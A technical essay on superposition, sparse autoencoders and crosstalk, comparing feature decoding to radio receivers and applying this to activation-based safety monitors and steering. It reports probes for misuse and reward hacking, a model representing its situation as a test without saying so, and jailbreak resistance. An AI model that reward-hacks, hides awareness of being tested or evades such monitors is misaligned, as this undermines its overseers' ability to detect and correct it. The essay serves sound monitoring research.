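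SAE reconstruction errors concentrate in particular kinds of text, so averaging a reading over many tokens of such text retains them, whereas it would gradually remove independent noise. The contexts that a small SAE reconstructs poorly are largely the ones that a larger SAE also reconstructs poorly, and a linear function of the activation can predict the squared length of the error vector with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95.

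A residual's variance can also be a poor measure of its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the vector for a concept into two parts. The first part was a combination of a few directions chosen for their effect on the output, and contained only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Replacing this part with the corresponding part of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5%. An SAE could therefore explain over 90% of the variance and still miss the part that most affects the output.

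Structured residuals are a smaller problem for linear filters than for cancellation. The covariance matrix of the activations includes every feature, even those missing from the decoder's dictionary, so an MMSE filter suppresses interference from those too. Cancellation subtracts features one by one, so it can remove only those in the dictionary.

### One fixed direction per signal

Some properties need a representation with more than one dimension. The hour of the day and the month of the year are cyclical, and a position on a map has two coordinates. These properties can still consist of ordinary linear features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network trained to judge the relative positions of American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities held out from the probes' training data with an R²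 of 0.98.

The network also relied on these coordinates. Its accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept the coordinates and removed the variation in all other directions, which made up more than 90% of the dimensions. Removing the coordinates instead reduced accuracy to 22.4%. A network that added numbers on a circle, as on a clock face, gave similar results for the sine and cosine of each angle.

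These features violate a different assumption, sparsity. Every city has a latitude and a longitude, so both are nonzero on almost every input. An SAE that allows only positive strengths and is trained to keep few of them nonzero may cover a circle with many directions instead of using its two axes. With twelve evenly spaced directions and one latent active at a time, the average unexplained variance is 2.3%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes 57 directions. The latents look like separate features, although the network stores only two numbers.

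A circle can also arise from correlations. In the word-compression network, each month has its own direction, and these directions form a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Several months can be active at once, but a number on a clock face has only one angle at a time, so checking whether the points on a circle occur together helps to distinguish the two cases.

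Radio receivers routinely handle two-dimensional signals. In phase modulation, the sender encodes a symbol in the phase of a carrier wave, and the receiver measures a cosine and a sine component. A decoder for neural features could likewise search for planes instead of single directions, but it would produce more false alarms. In the example layer, the crosstalk on an inactive feature with a single direction exceeds half of a feature's strength with a probability of 0.9%. If the feature occupies a plane and can have any angle, the decoder must use the length of the projection onto the plane, and crosstalk exceeds the same threshold with a probability of 6%.

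Features that curve through many dimensions are a bigger problem. Shi and colleagues mention a language model that represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. Enough straight directions can approximate a curve as closely as desired, so curvature alone does not prove that an SAE must leave a residual. But curvature may make the number of latents much larger than the number of properties the network represents.

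### A receiver separate from the sender

Radio standards fix the codes, and manufacturers then build receivers for them. In a network, the next layer is the receiver, and training adjusts it together with the layers that write the features. This layer doesn't need an explicit codebook or a list of signal strengths, only feature readings accurate enough for its computation.

Such a layer can clean up the signal it passes on. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) analyses a construction in which each yes-or-no feature has a random code, which is a small set of neurons. The next layer reads a feature by averaging over its neurons, which gives 1 for an active feature and a small value for an inactive one. It then writes the features in a new code, and a few offsets and ReLUs push values below one half to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. Errors therefore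 do not accumulate from layer to layer. Digital repeaters on long cables work similarly, since they detect which symbol arrived and send a clean copy.

Overlap can even carry out the computation. In Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, a network must detect when inputs x₃ and x₆ are both true. It connects both inputs to the same set of neurons, for example neurons 4 and 10, and each of these computes

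$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$$

The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The researchers call the shared set a feature channel code. A radio receiver could not tell apart two users with the same code, but the network needs only the sum of the two inputs.

Crosstalk arises when channels share neurons. If neurons 4 and 10 form the channel for x₃ and x₆, and neuron 4 also belongs to the channel for x₂ and x₇, then when only x₂ and x₃ are true, neuron 4 receives 2 and fires, but neuron 10 does not. The average over the first channel is then 0.5, although x₆ is false. With six neurons per channel and one shared, the average would be only 0.17. Adler and colleagues found such codes much more often than expected by chance in small networks trained on logical formulas, mostly with a single hidden layer. Accuracy fell once the formulas needed more codes than the network could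 fit, and training did not find another strategy.

Computing in this way requires much more width than storing features. One reason is that the construction reads and rewrites the features in a single matrix multiplication, with no threshold in between to remove the small errors in the readings of inactive features. These errors are rewritten too, so the noise grows directly with the number of features N, whereas in storage a larger N only adds chances for false alarms. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the noise on each neuron is of order N(log N)²/n², where n is the number of neurons, so n must be of order √N log N to keep the noise small.

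They also derive a lower bound on the number of neurons by counting. A layer that can reorder N features in any way needs different weights for each of the N! reorderings, which takes about N log₂ N bits. A single n × n matrix with 8-bit weights holds 8n² bits, so a million features require at least 1,520 neurons and a billion require about 60,000. For comparison, a 768-dimensional layer could store a billion features with five active at a time.

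Shi and colleagues point out that this limit applies to architectures that must be able to perform every task in a family. A network trained for one function may need far fewer neurons. The construction also becomes impractical when many features are active, because its width grows by a factor of order k2^k log N, where k is the number of active features. For k = 34, k2^k is already about 580 billion. The results still make it doubtful that a model uses nearly as many features as its layers could store.

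Joint training makes the network harder to understand from outside. If two layers both hold features in superposition, the effective weight from one feature to another includes the overlaps of their directions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the weights that result only from these overlaps interference weights. In the running example, a linear layer that should copy all 16,384 features unchanged would give each feature one intended weight of 1 and 16,383 interference weights, typically of size 0.035. The squares of a feature's interference weights add up to at least 20.3 on average, compared with 1 for the intended weight.

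In this example, one could keep only the large weights. Olah and colleagues constructed a network in which that fails because weak intended connections are about as large as interference. Measuring the change in loss from removing each connection would distinguish them better, but ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections to test. Training the same small network twice offers another clue, since only the intended weights tend to agree between runs.

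Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that alignment research may be able to ignore interference weights, but stress that this idea needs serious scrutiny. The weights do affect the network's behaviour, and some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

An outside receiver, such as a linear probe, can also decode information that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that even suitable random layers make the AND of every pair of their inputs linearly readable. A probe for one of these ANDs would succeed even if no later layer had learned to use it.

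### Countable errors

Engineers measure a radio receiver's error rate by transmitting known symbols and counting the mistakes. Nobody can do this for all the features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether an SAE must learn correct directions to do well on these tests. One control fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains everything else. A "soft-frozen" control lets the directions move but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or more.

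On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the controls nearly matched fully trained SAEs on several tests. For how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a short description, the controls scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for classifying texts with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests targeted edits.

The soft-frozen control is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. The completely frozen decoder, a stricter control, did clearly worse on some tests. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen version. On RAVEL it scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. But it matched the trained SAE in single-latent classification,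 where both scored 0.70 with about 225 active latents. Among more than 70,000 latents, some random direction will usually correlate with a given topic.

The same study used artificial data to compare reconstruction with the recovery of known features. The data combined 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true directions, while the other three designs found only 7 to 9%, almost all belonging to the most common features.

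These data are far more crowded than the example layer. With an active load of 0.2, the lasso would need about 344 dimensions to identify the active features, even if given every direction. But when all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the directions. Learning a direction can be easier than decoding a single input, because errors in individual inputs average out over the training data. Crowding alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the other designs failed in that setting.

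Researchers can partly count errors on networks trained on board games, because the rules determine the state of the board after every move. Shi and colleagues report a study of a transformer trained on chess moves. From the features of the best SAEs, researchers reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random copy of the network and 0.98 for linear probes on the trained network. In these models, the indirect tests sometimes failed to distinguish SAEs that differed in how well they captured the board.

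Such checks, like labelled test sets for language models, cover only properties that someone has listed in advance. A researcher can directly count a probe's misses and false alarms on those properties, but has no comparable error rate for features that nobody has named.

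## Detecting rare safety-relevant features

A safety monitor usually looks for a named property, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack, so researchers can use labelled examples to measure how often it errs. The property is typically rare and may be weak, while the features that interfere with it, such as the text's topic and format, are common and often strong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Some of the limits due to crosstalk, however, are easy to calculate.

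### False alarms when the target is rare

In the example layer, 34 active features of strength 1 in 768 dimensions produce crosstalk with a spread of 0.21. Suppose the target also has strength 1 when active, and is active on one input in 2,000, as often as the rarest features in the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Then 500 of a million inputs contain the target. If the crosstalk is normally distributed, a matched filter gives the following results.

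| Crosstalk variance | Threshold | Targets detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 496 | 8,740 | 5% |
| Full | 0.8 | 415 | 72 | 85% |
| Half | 0.5 | 500 | 389 | 56% |
| Half | 0.65 | 495 | 6 | 99% |
| Half | 0.8 | 455 | 0 | nearly 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter raises a false alarm on only 0.9% of inputs without the target, but these inputs outnumber those with the target by 1,999 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes 99% of the false alarms, but the filter then misses 17% of the targets.

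Half a feature's strength is the best threshold only for a feature that is active on half of all inputs. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold for a feature active with probability p is

$$t = \frac12 + s^2 \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where s² is the crosstalk variance. This gives 0.84 for the target here. An operator who worries more about misses would choose a lower value.

Removing half the crosstalk variance s² greatly reduces false alarms, because their probability at threshold t falls roughly as e^(−t²/(2s²)) and halving s² squares this factor. The operator can then lower the threshold to about 0.57 while keeping the number of false alarms at 72, and the monitor misses one target instead of 85.

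Reducing crosstalk helps even more with weak targets. If the target's strength is 0.5, a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 detects 38 of the 500 occurrences. With half the crosstalk variance and the same number of false alarms, it detects 165, and with a tenth of the variance it detects practically all of them.

These figures are sensitive to the assumed base rate and to the assumption that every input has the same number of active features. If the target is active on only one input in 100,000, the threshold of 0.8 gives eight detections and the same 72 false alarms. If half of the inputs have 24 active features and the other half have 44, the average is still 34, but false alarms at this threshold rise from 72 to about 210, nearly all of them on the inputs with 44.

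### Three monitor designs

The simplest monitor is a supervised linear probe. It can come close to the matched filter or improve on it, but only with enough examples of the target. A difference-of-means probe averages the activations of n such examples, and the other features in them do not average out completely. In the example layer, its direction has a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+34/n}}$$

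with the true one. With 1,000 examples, the similarity is 0.98 and the probe misses 19% of targets at 72 false alarms per million inputs. With 100 examples it misses 38%, and with ten it misses 94%. Collecting 100 examples of a feature that is active once in 2,000 inputs means searching about 200,000 inputs. Pairs of texts that differ only in the target are a much cheaper source, because the other features cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other.

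A monitor can also work without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons as detectors. They chose the neurons by the text that activates them and by their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

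A more elaborate design removes a few known strong interferers first. If their directions are the columns of a matrix B, the probe becomes

$$v = w - B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top w$$

where w is the original probe direction. This is a decorrelator for the listed features only. It suppresses them at any strength, and because v is still one fixed direction, it costs no more to run than an ordinary probe. Removing m random directions takes away a fraction m/d of the signal's power. If the listed features cause a fraction q of the crosstalk variance, the signal-to-interference ratio is multiplied by

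$$\frac{1-m/d}{1-q}$$

In the example layer, removing 384 directions therefore helps only if they cause more than half of the crosstalk variance, while removing two does almost no harm.

Full joint decoding estimates all the active features and subtracts all of them except the target. It needs a complete dictionary and many passes through it. Even if the decoder identifies every active feature, errors in the learned directions leave about 31% of the crosstalk variance, as calculated earlier.

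The comparison of designs adds two features of strength 4 to the 34 of strength 1, and these two contribute almost half of the crosstalk variance. The table assumes exact directions for the target and the two strong features, and thresholds that allow 72 false alarms per million inputs. Joint decoding uses ten rounds and makes no identification errors.

| Design | Directions needed | Multiplications per token | Targets missed |
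|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-filter probe | Target | 768 | 65% |
| Probe with two interferers removed | Target and two others | 768 | 17% |
| Joint decoding | Target and all 16,384 others | 250 million | 1% |

Removing two directions yields three quarters of the benefit of joint decoding with none of the extra computation at run time. However, a well-trained probe may already suppress the two features. The formula for unequal powers implies that a probe that converges to the MMSE filter cuts the interference from a feature of strength 4 by about three quarters if the feature is active on 1% of inputs, but only by about 15% if it is active on 0.05%. Listing interferers by hand is therefore most useful for strong features that were rare in the training data and become common after deployment. If a listed feature is real evidence for the target, removing it makes the monitor less accurate on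 typical inputs.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a ready-made dictionary of features, and a probe that uses only a few of its latents might ignore irrelevant ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers selected the SAE latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers applied directly to the activations.

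Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher who picks the best method by validation score does better when SAE probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. They expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, so they also reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5% and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these conditions. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong alternative.

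In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse). A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

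In one control, linear probes applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did significantly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks, so part of the information about harmful intent must have been in the residual that the SAE discards. A monitor that uses a joint decoder to cancel interference should keep this residual and apply the target's own direction to it, instead of relying on the dictionary's latents alone.

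Smith and colleagues consider two explanations for the failure of sparse probes. The SAE may have learned the concept badly, or the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many weaker clues. The second explanation fits the radio comparison poorly because the other features would then carry the signal, and subtracting them would remove it. The first could explain the failure by itself, since SAEs also fell short of probes on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, where every target has its own direction.

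SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find faults in their data. The latents showed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected this before training the final probes. They suspect that with more time they could have found these differences without SAEs. After these and other negative results, the team deprioritised SAE research. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move towards solving safety problems directly.

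None of these experiments tested a target nearly as rare as the one in the example, which is active once in 2,000 inputs. The rarest class in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues was a hundred times as common. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it. The matched filter in the example has an AUC of 0.9996 but a precision of only 5% at a threshold of 0.5. With the two strong interferers added, the AUC is still 0.992, but the filter misses 65% of the targets at 72 false alarms per million.

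Measuring such low false-alarm rates also requires large test sets. Smith and colleagues tested on 3,850 new prompts. Even if all of them had been harmless and none had caused a false alarm, this would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below 0.08%. That limit is more than ten times the 0.007% rate given by the threshold of 0.8 in the example.

### Familiar features in new combinations

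In theory, cancellation should help a monitor most when features from its training data occur in new combinations. Suppose a probe is trained to detect requests for cyberattacks, and a feature for hacking vocabulary is active in 80% of the training examples that contain such a request and in none of the others. A difference-of-means probe then has the direction w_attack + 0.8w_vocabulary. If w_attack and w_vocabulary are perpendicular, the average reading is 1.64 with a request and 0 without one, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 0.82.

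A system administrator's question about how to defend a network activates only the vocabulary feature, which gives a probe reading of 0.8. With the crosstalk in the example layer, nearly half of such questions cause a false alarm. An attack request without the usual vocabulary gives a reading of 1, and the probe misses a quarter of these requests. A decoder with separate directions for the two features does not have this problem.

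An easier solution is to include enough defensive questions in the training data to make the vocabulary equally common in both classes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do this by training a Google DeepMind probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks partly on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks. But developers can only add combinations they have thought of.

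The best evidence that cancellation helps with new combinations of features comes from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments on artificial data. Decoding each input separately beat linear probes when the target feature appeared alongside different features. Experiments on language models suggest the opposite, but they tested SAE probes instead of cancellation. The closest to a test of new combinations is Smith and colleagues' use of new jailbreaks, which wrapped harmful requests in unfamiliar instructions. They also added tasks that make a harmful text harmless, such as listing synonyms for its key words. A linear probe trained on other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks handled these almost perfectly, so cancellation had little room to improve on it.

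Kantamneni and colleagues changed the inputs of eight tasks in other ways, for example by translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations. To find out why, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance to the task. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, so irrelevant latents caused part of the poor performance. A third task, recognising politicians, seemed to need all eight latents.

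All these changes probably introduced new features as well as new combinations, and cancellation cannot remove a feature that is missing from the dictionary. The SAEs also had one-pass encoders. A direct test would use training data in which two properties never occur together and test inputs that have both, and would compare results from the same dictionary with and without cancellation. If a probe trained on varied data did as well as the decoder with cancellation, the extra computation for cancellation would be hard to justify.

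### Monitors in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues developed the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from a middle layer. Their best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the input, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes cost so little because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway.

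The main difficulty was the length of real inputs. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. Crosstalk makes long prompts harder to monitor. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, the target is active on ten consecutive ones, and crosstalk is independent from token to token. Averaging the readings over the whole prompt reduces the signal to 0.001, about half the spread of the averaged crosstalk. If the monitor instead raises an alarm whenever any token's reading exceeds 0.8, about half the harmless prompts of this length trigger it.

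Averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average solves both problems. Crosstalk in each window has a spread of 0.07, while a window that coincides with the dangerous passage gives a full reading of 1. One of Kramár and colleagues' new designs does this but weights the tokens in each window by their estimated relevance. Another adds up the highest token scores from several detectors. In real text, topic and style persist from one token to the next, so averaging removes less crosstalk than it does here.

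The probes needed both the right architecture and varied training data to work on new kinds of input. They still had some trouble with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, which suggests more room for improvement than Smith and colleagues' nearly perfect results did. People who try to evade a monitor raise all of these error rates.

Kramár and colleagues reduced errors further by combining the probe with a language model. Their system accepts inputs with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large. In another comparison, a combined system had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

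The same arrangement would make joint decoding practical. In the example with 34 interfering features, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags 0.9% of inputs and catches 496 of the 500 targets. With BeFOND's largest dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, ten rounds of decoding on every input take about nine times as much compute as running the model. Decoding only the flagged inputs reduces this to about 8% of the compute used to run the model. If 31% of the crosstalk variance remained after decoding, a second threshold of 0.5 would leave at most about ten false alarms per million inputs.

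A joint decoder would then be an alternative to the language model as the second reader. The language model's advantage is that it reads the text, so its mistakes have causes other than crosstalk. But the text may not contain the evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason why monitors that read activations have become more urgent.

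Such monitors might catch reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes for reward hacking on three large open models in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Goodfire first found a direction for reward hacking by taking a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples. The direction also responds to ordinary text about related ideas, such as a passage on computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and they generalise well beyond their training data.

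These results are weak evidence about detecting rare targets, because the models hacked their rewards in 50 to 96% of runs. At a base rate of 50%, even the matched filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have a precision of 99%.

Anthropic's newer tools translate a whole activation into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like a joint decoder, the pair must account for everything in the activation at once, but without a list of directions or a named target. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

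Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Generating a 100-token description takes roughly 100 times as much computation as the model needs to produce one token, while a linear probe on a model the size of Gemma-2-2B takes about a millionth of the computation for one token. These descriptions, like joint decoding, are therefore better reserved for flagged inputs.

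## Steering without disturbing other features

When a monitor flags an input, one possible response is to steer the model, for example by adding a vector that strengthens the feature that leads it to refuse. The vector also affects every other readout that overlaps it, just as a radio transmission reaches unintended receivers.

In the example layer, with 34 of 16,384 features active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions, a push of strength α typically shifts another feature's matched-filter reading by α/√768. The push therefore adds as much crosstalk variance as α² ordinary active features. With a threshold at half a feature's strength, there are 143 false alarms per input without a push, 157 with a push of strength 1, about 580 at strength 5 and about 1,900 at strength 10. Averaging over tokens doesn't remove this interference, because the push shifts each feature in the same direction every time.

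### Precoding and the zero-forcing vector

Phones in different places can't pool what they receive to cancel interference, so the sender has to prevent it. A base station with several antennas can do this by precoding, which means shaping its transmission so that the signal for one phone cancels out at the others. Moustakas (2016), in *Modern Telecommunications*, describes zero forcing, a form of precoding that multiplies the symbols by the pseudoinverse of the channel matrix. Each phone then receives only its own symbol and noise, but the base station has to transmit with more power.

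For steering, let v_t be the direction along which later layers read the target feature, and let the columns of B be the reading directions of n features to protect. All have length 1. The experimenter wants the shortest vector s that raises the target's reading by α and leaves the protected readings unchanged, so that v_t · s = α and Bᵀs = 0. Let u be the part of v_t that is orthogonal to all the protected directions:

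$$u = v_t - B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top v_t$$

Since s must be orthogonal to the protected directions too, v_t · s equals u · s. For a given length of s, this product is largest when s points along u, so the shortest solution is

$$s = \frac{\alpha\, u}{\|u\|^2}$$

This is the decorrelator with reading and writing directions exchanged.

Suppose the only protected direction, v₁, overlaps the target by 0.2. An ordinary push of strength 10 along v_t would shift the protected reading by 2. The zero-forcing vector s points along v_t − 0.2v₁, which has a squared length of 0.96, so s has length 10/√0.96 ≈ 10.2. It leaves the protected reading unchanged and is only 2% longer than the ordinary push. With an overlap of 0.9, it would have to be 2.3 times as long as the ordinary push.

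*Diversity of MIMO Linear Precoding* (2012) notes that simply inverting the channel generally performs poorly, because some combinations of signals barely get through and need a lot of power. The usual fix is to add a constant to the matrix before inverting it. *Large System Analysis of Cooperative Multi-cell Downlink Transmission via Regularized Channel Inversion* (2013) describes zero forcing and the matched filter as the two extremes of this method, where the constant is zero and infinite respectively. In the example, a constant of 1 means subtracting 0.1v₁ instead of 0.2v₁, which removes about half of the side effect and makes the vector only 0.5% longer.

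Zero forcing also needs accurate estimates of the feature directions. If the estimate of v₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true direction, and the error is orthogonal to the target direction, about a third of the unwanted shift along v₁ remains.

### The cost of protecting many directions

Random protected directions span n of the d dimensions and contain, on average, a fraction n/d of the squared length of v_t. The squared length of u is then about 1 − n/d, and the steering vector has length

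$$\|s\| \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-n/d}}$$

The table applies this to the example layer with α = 1. The last column is the sum of the squared shifts of all non-target features, assuming random directions.

| Protected directions | Length of the vector | Sum of squared shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 |
| 77 | 1.05 | 24 |
| 384 | 1.41 | 42 |
| 691 | 3.16 | 204 |
| 768 or more | no solution | |

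Protecting half as many directions as there are dimensions makes the steering vector 41% longer, while protecting 768 random directions makes steering impossible.

Protection also increases the total disturbance. If the reading directions form a tight frame, the squared shifts of all the readings, including the target's, add up to (N/d)‖s‖², so the longer steering vector s that protection requires makes the total larger. With zero forcing, the unprotected features gain more disturbance than the protected ones lose, so it is worthwhile only when a few features matter much more than the rest.

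Base stations face the same trade-off when they serve more users. In *Large System Analysis of Linear Precoding in Correlated MISO Broadcast Channels* (2009), Wagner, Couillet and colleagues derived the number of users that maximises the total data rate under zero forcing when the base station knows the channel imperfectly.

The effective number of dimensions in a language model may be much smaller than d. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), 86 to 94% of the activation space has no effect on the output to a first approximation. In a 768-dimensional layer, this would leave only 46 to 108 dimensions for both steering and protecting other features. With 100 usable dimensions, protecting 50 directions within them would require a push 41% larger for the same effect. This estimate is too pessimistic if the usable dimensions differ from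 input to input.

### Why reading directions matter

Steering disturbs a feature only if it changes the value that later layers read for that feature. In the two-sensor example from work on brain recordings, the signal's writing direction was (1, 0) and the best reading direction was (1, −1). A push along (0, 1) is orthogonal to the writing direction but changes the reading by −1. A push along (1, 1) overlaps the writing direction but leaves the reading unchanged, because it is orthogonal to the reading direction. An experimenter who wants to protect a feature therefore needs to check pushes against its reading direction rather than its writing direction.

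The reading direction of a feature in a later layer is the gradient of that feature's strength with respect to the steered activation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses this approximation to explain why steering some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features disturbs other features more. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured the changes in SAE features one to four layers later.

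Statistics computed before steering predicted the side effects in all four models, but the best predictor varied. In GPT-2 small it was the crowding of the decoder (writing) directions, and in Gemma-2-2B it was the geometry of the encoder (reading) directions. The features Duan chose using these predictions disturbed other features less on new text in three of the four models. Overlap therefore helps predict side effects, but no single measure of it works in every model.

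### Null-space steering

The condition Bᵀs = 0 means that s is in the null space of Bᵀ, the set of vectors that Bᵀ maps to zero. Several recent steering methods impose conditions of this kind, though they protect different things.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make a model refuse harmful requests without affecting harmless ones. Their steering vector depends on the activation:

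$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix Δ should map the activation of a harmful prompt to a vector r that causes refusal, and the activation of a harmless prompt to zero. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions along which these activations are nearly zero. They restrict Δ to act only on those directions, then fit it by least squares to map activations from harmful prompts to r.

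The method was tested on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that each model resisted and its average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness. For comparison, the middle columns show the results of adding the refusal vector r to every prompt.

| Model | Resisted: unsteered | r always | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: unsteered | r always | AlphaSteer |
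|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 100 | 92 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 100 | 97 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 99 | 98 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer keeps nearly all the protection of constant steering and loses almost no usefulness. However, its constraint determines which prompts to steer and does not protect other features during steering. If Δ had rank one, it would be rvᵀ, where v is a linear probe orthogonal to harmless activations and r is an ordinary steering vector. In radio terms, the zero forcing happens in the receiver. Selecting the right prompts is enough for refusal, because a model needs few of its other abilities while declining a request. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that also process images.

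If a model has to keep working while it is steered, particular readings need protection from the steering vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives a method for this inside attention heads, where the current token has a query vector and each token in the context has a key vector. The attention each context token receives depends on the inner product of its key with the query. If the experimenter adds a vector to the query, the keys are its reading directions. Only differences between keys matter, because raising all the inner products by the same amount leaves the attention unchanged.

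Luo and colleagues first made the steering vector orthogonal to the main directions in which keys differ. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the keys' variance largely eliminated the steering effect. Steering the query can work only by changing attention, so the protected directions included the ones that steering needed. The formula for random directions therefore doesn't apply here.

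SKOP is more selective. It identifies the few tokens that together receive 80% of a head's attention on ordinary tasks, and protects only the differences between those tokens' keys and the keys of all other tokens. Steering can therefore still shift attention among those few tokens. SKOP applies this protection only to the 20% of heads where the steering vector would disturb these differences most.

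On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary query steering reduced average accuracy on four tests of unrelated abilities from 59.6% to 26.6%, while SKOP kept it at 55.5%. SKOP steered the model almost as strongly as ordinary steering. For example, the corrigibility score, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.94 without steering, 3.22 with ordinary steering and 3.19 with SKOP. The projection also preserved most of the steering vector's length, as expected if a few directions cause most of the damage.

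Protecting a single direction can help too. Steering vectors for unrelated behaviours can make a model easier or harder to jailbreak when they overlap its refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that removing the overlapping component from the steering vector consistently reduced this side effect. Some of the effect remained, possibly because refusal directions are usually computed as differences of means, which makes them writing directions.

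### Measuring the side effects first

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured the effects of steering Gemma-2-2B much as a base station measures its channel. They steered the model with 50,000 vectors, passed the generated text back through the unsteered model, and recorded the average change in each of 16,384 SAE features. They then fitted a linear map from steering vectors to these changes.

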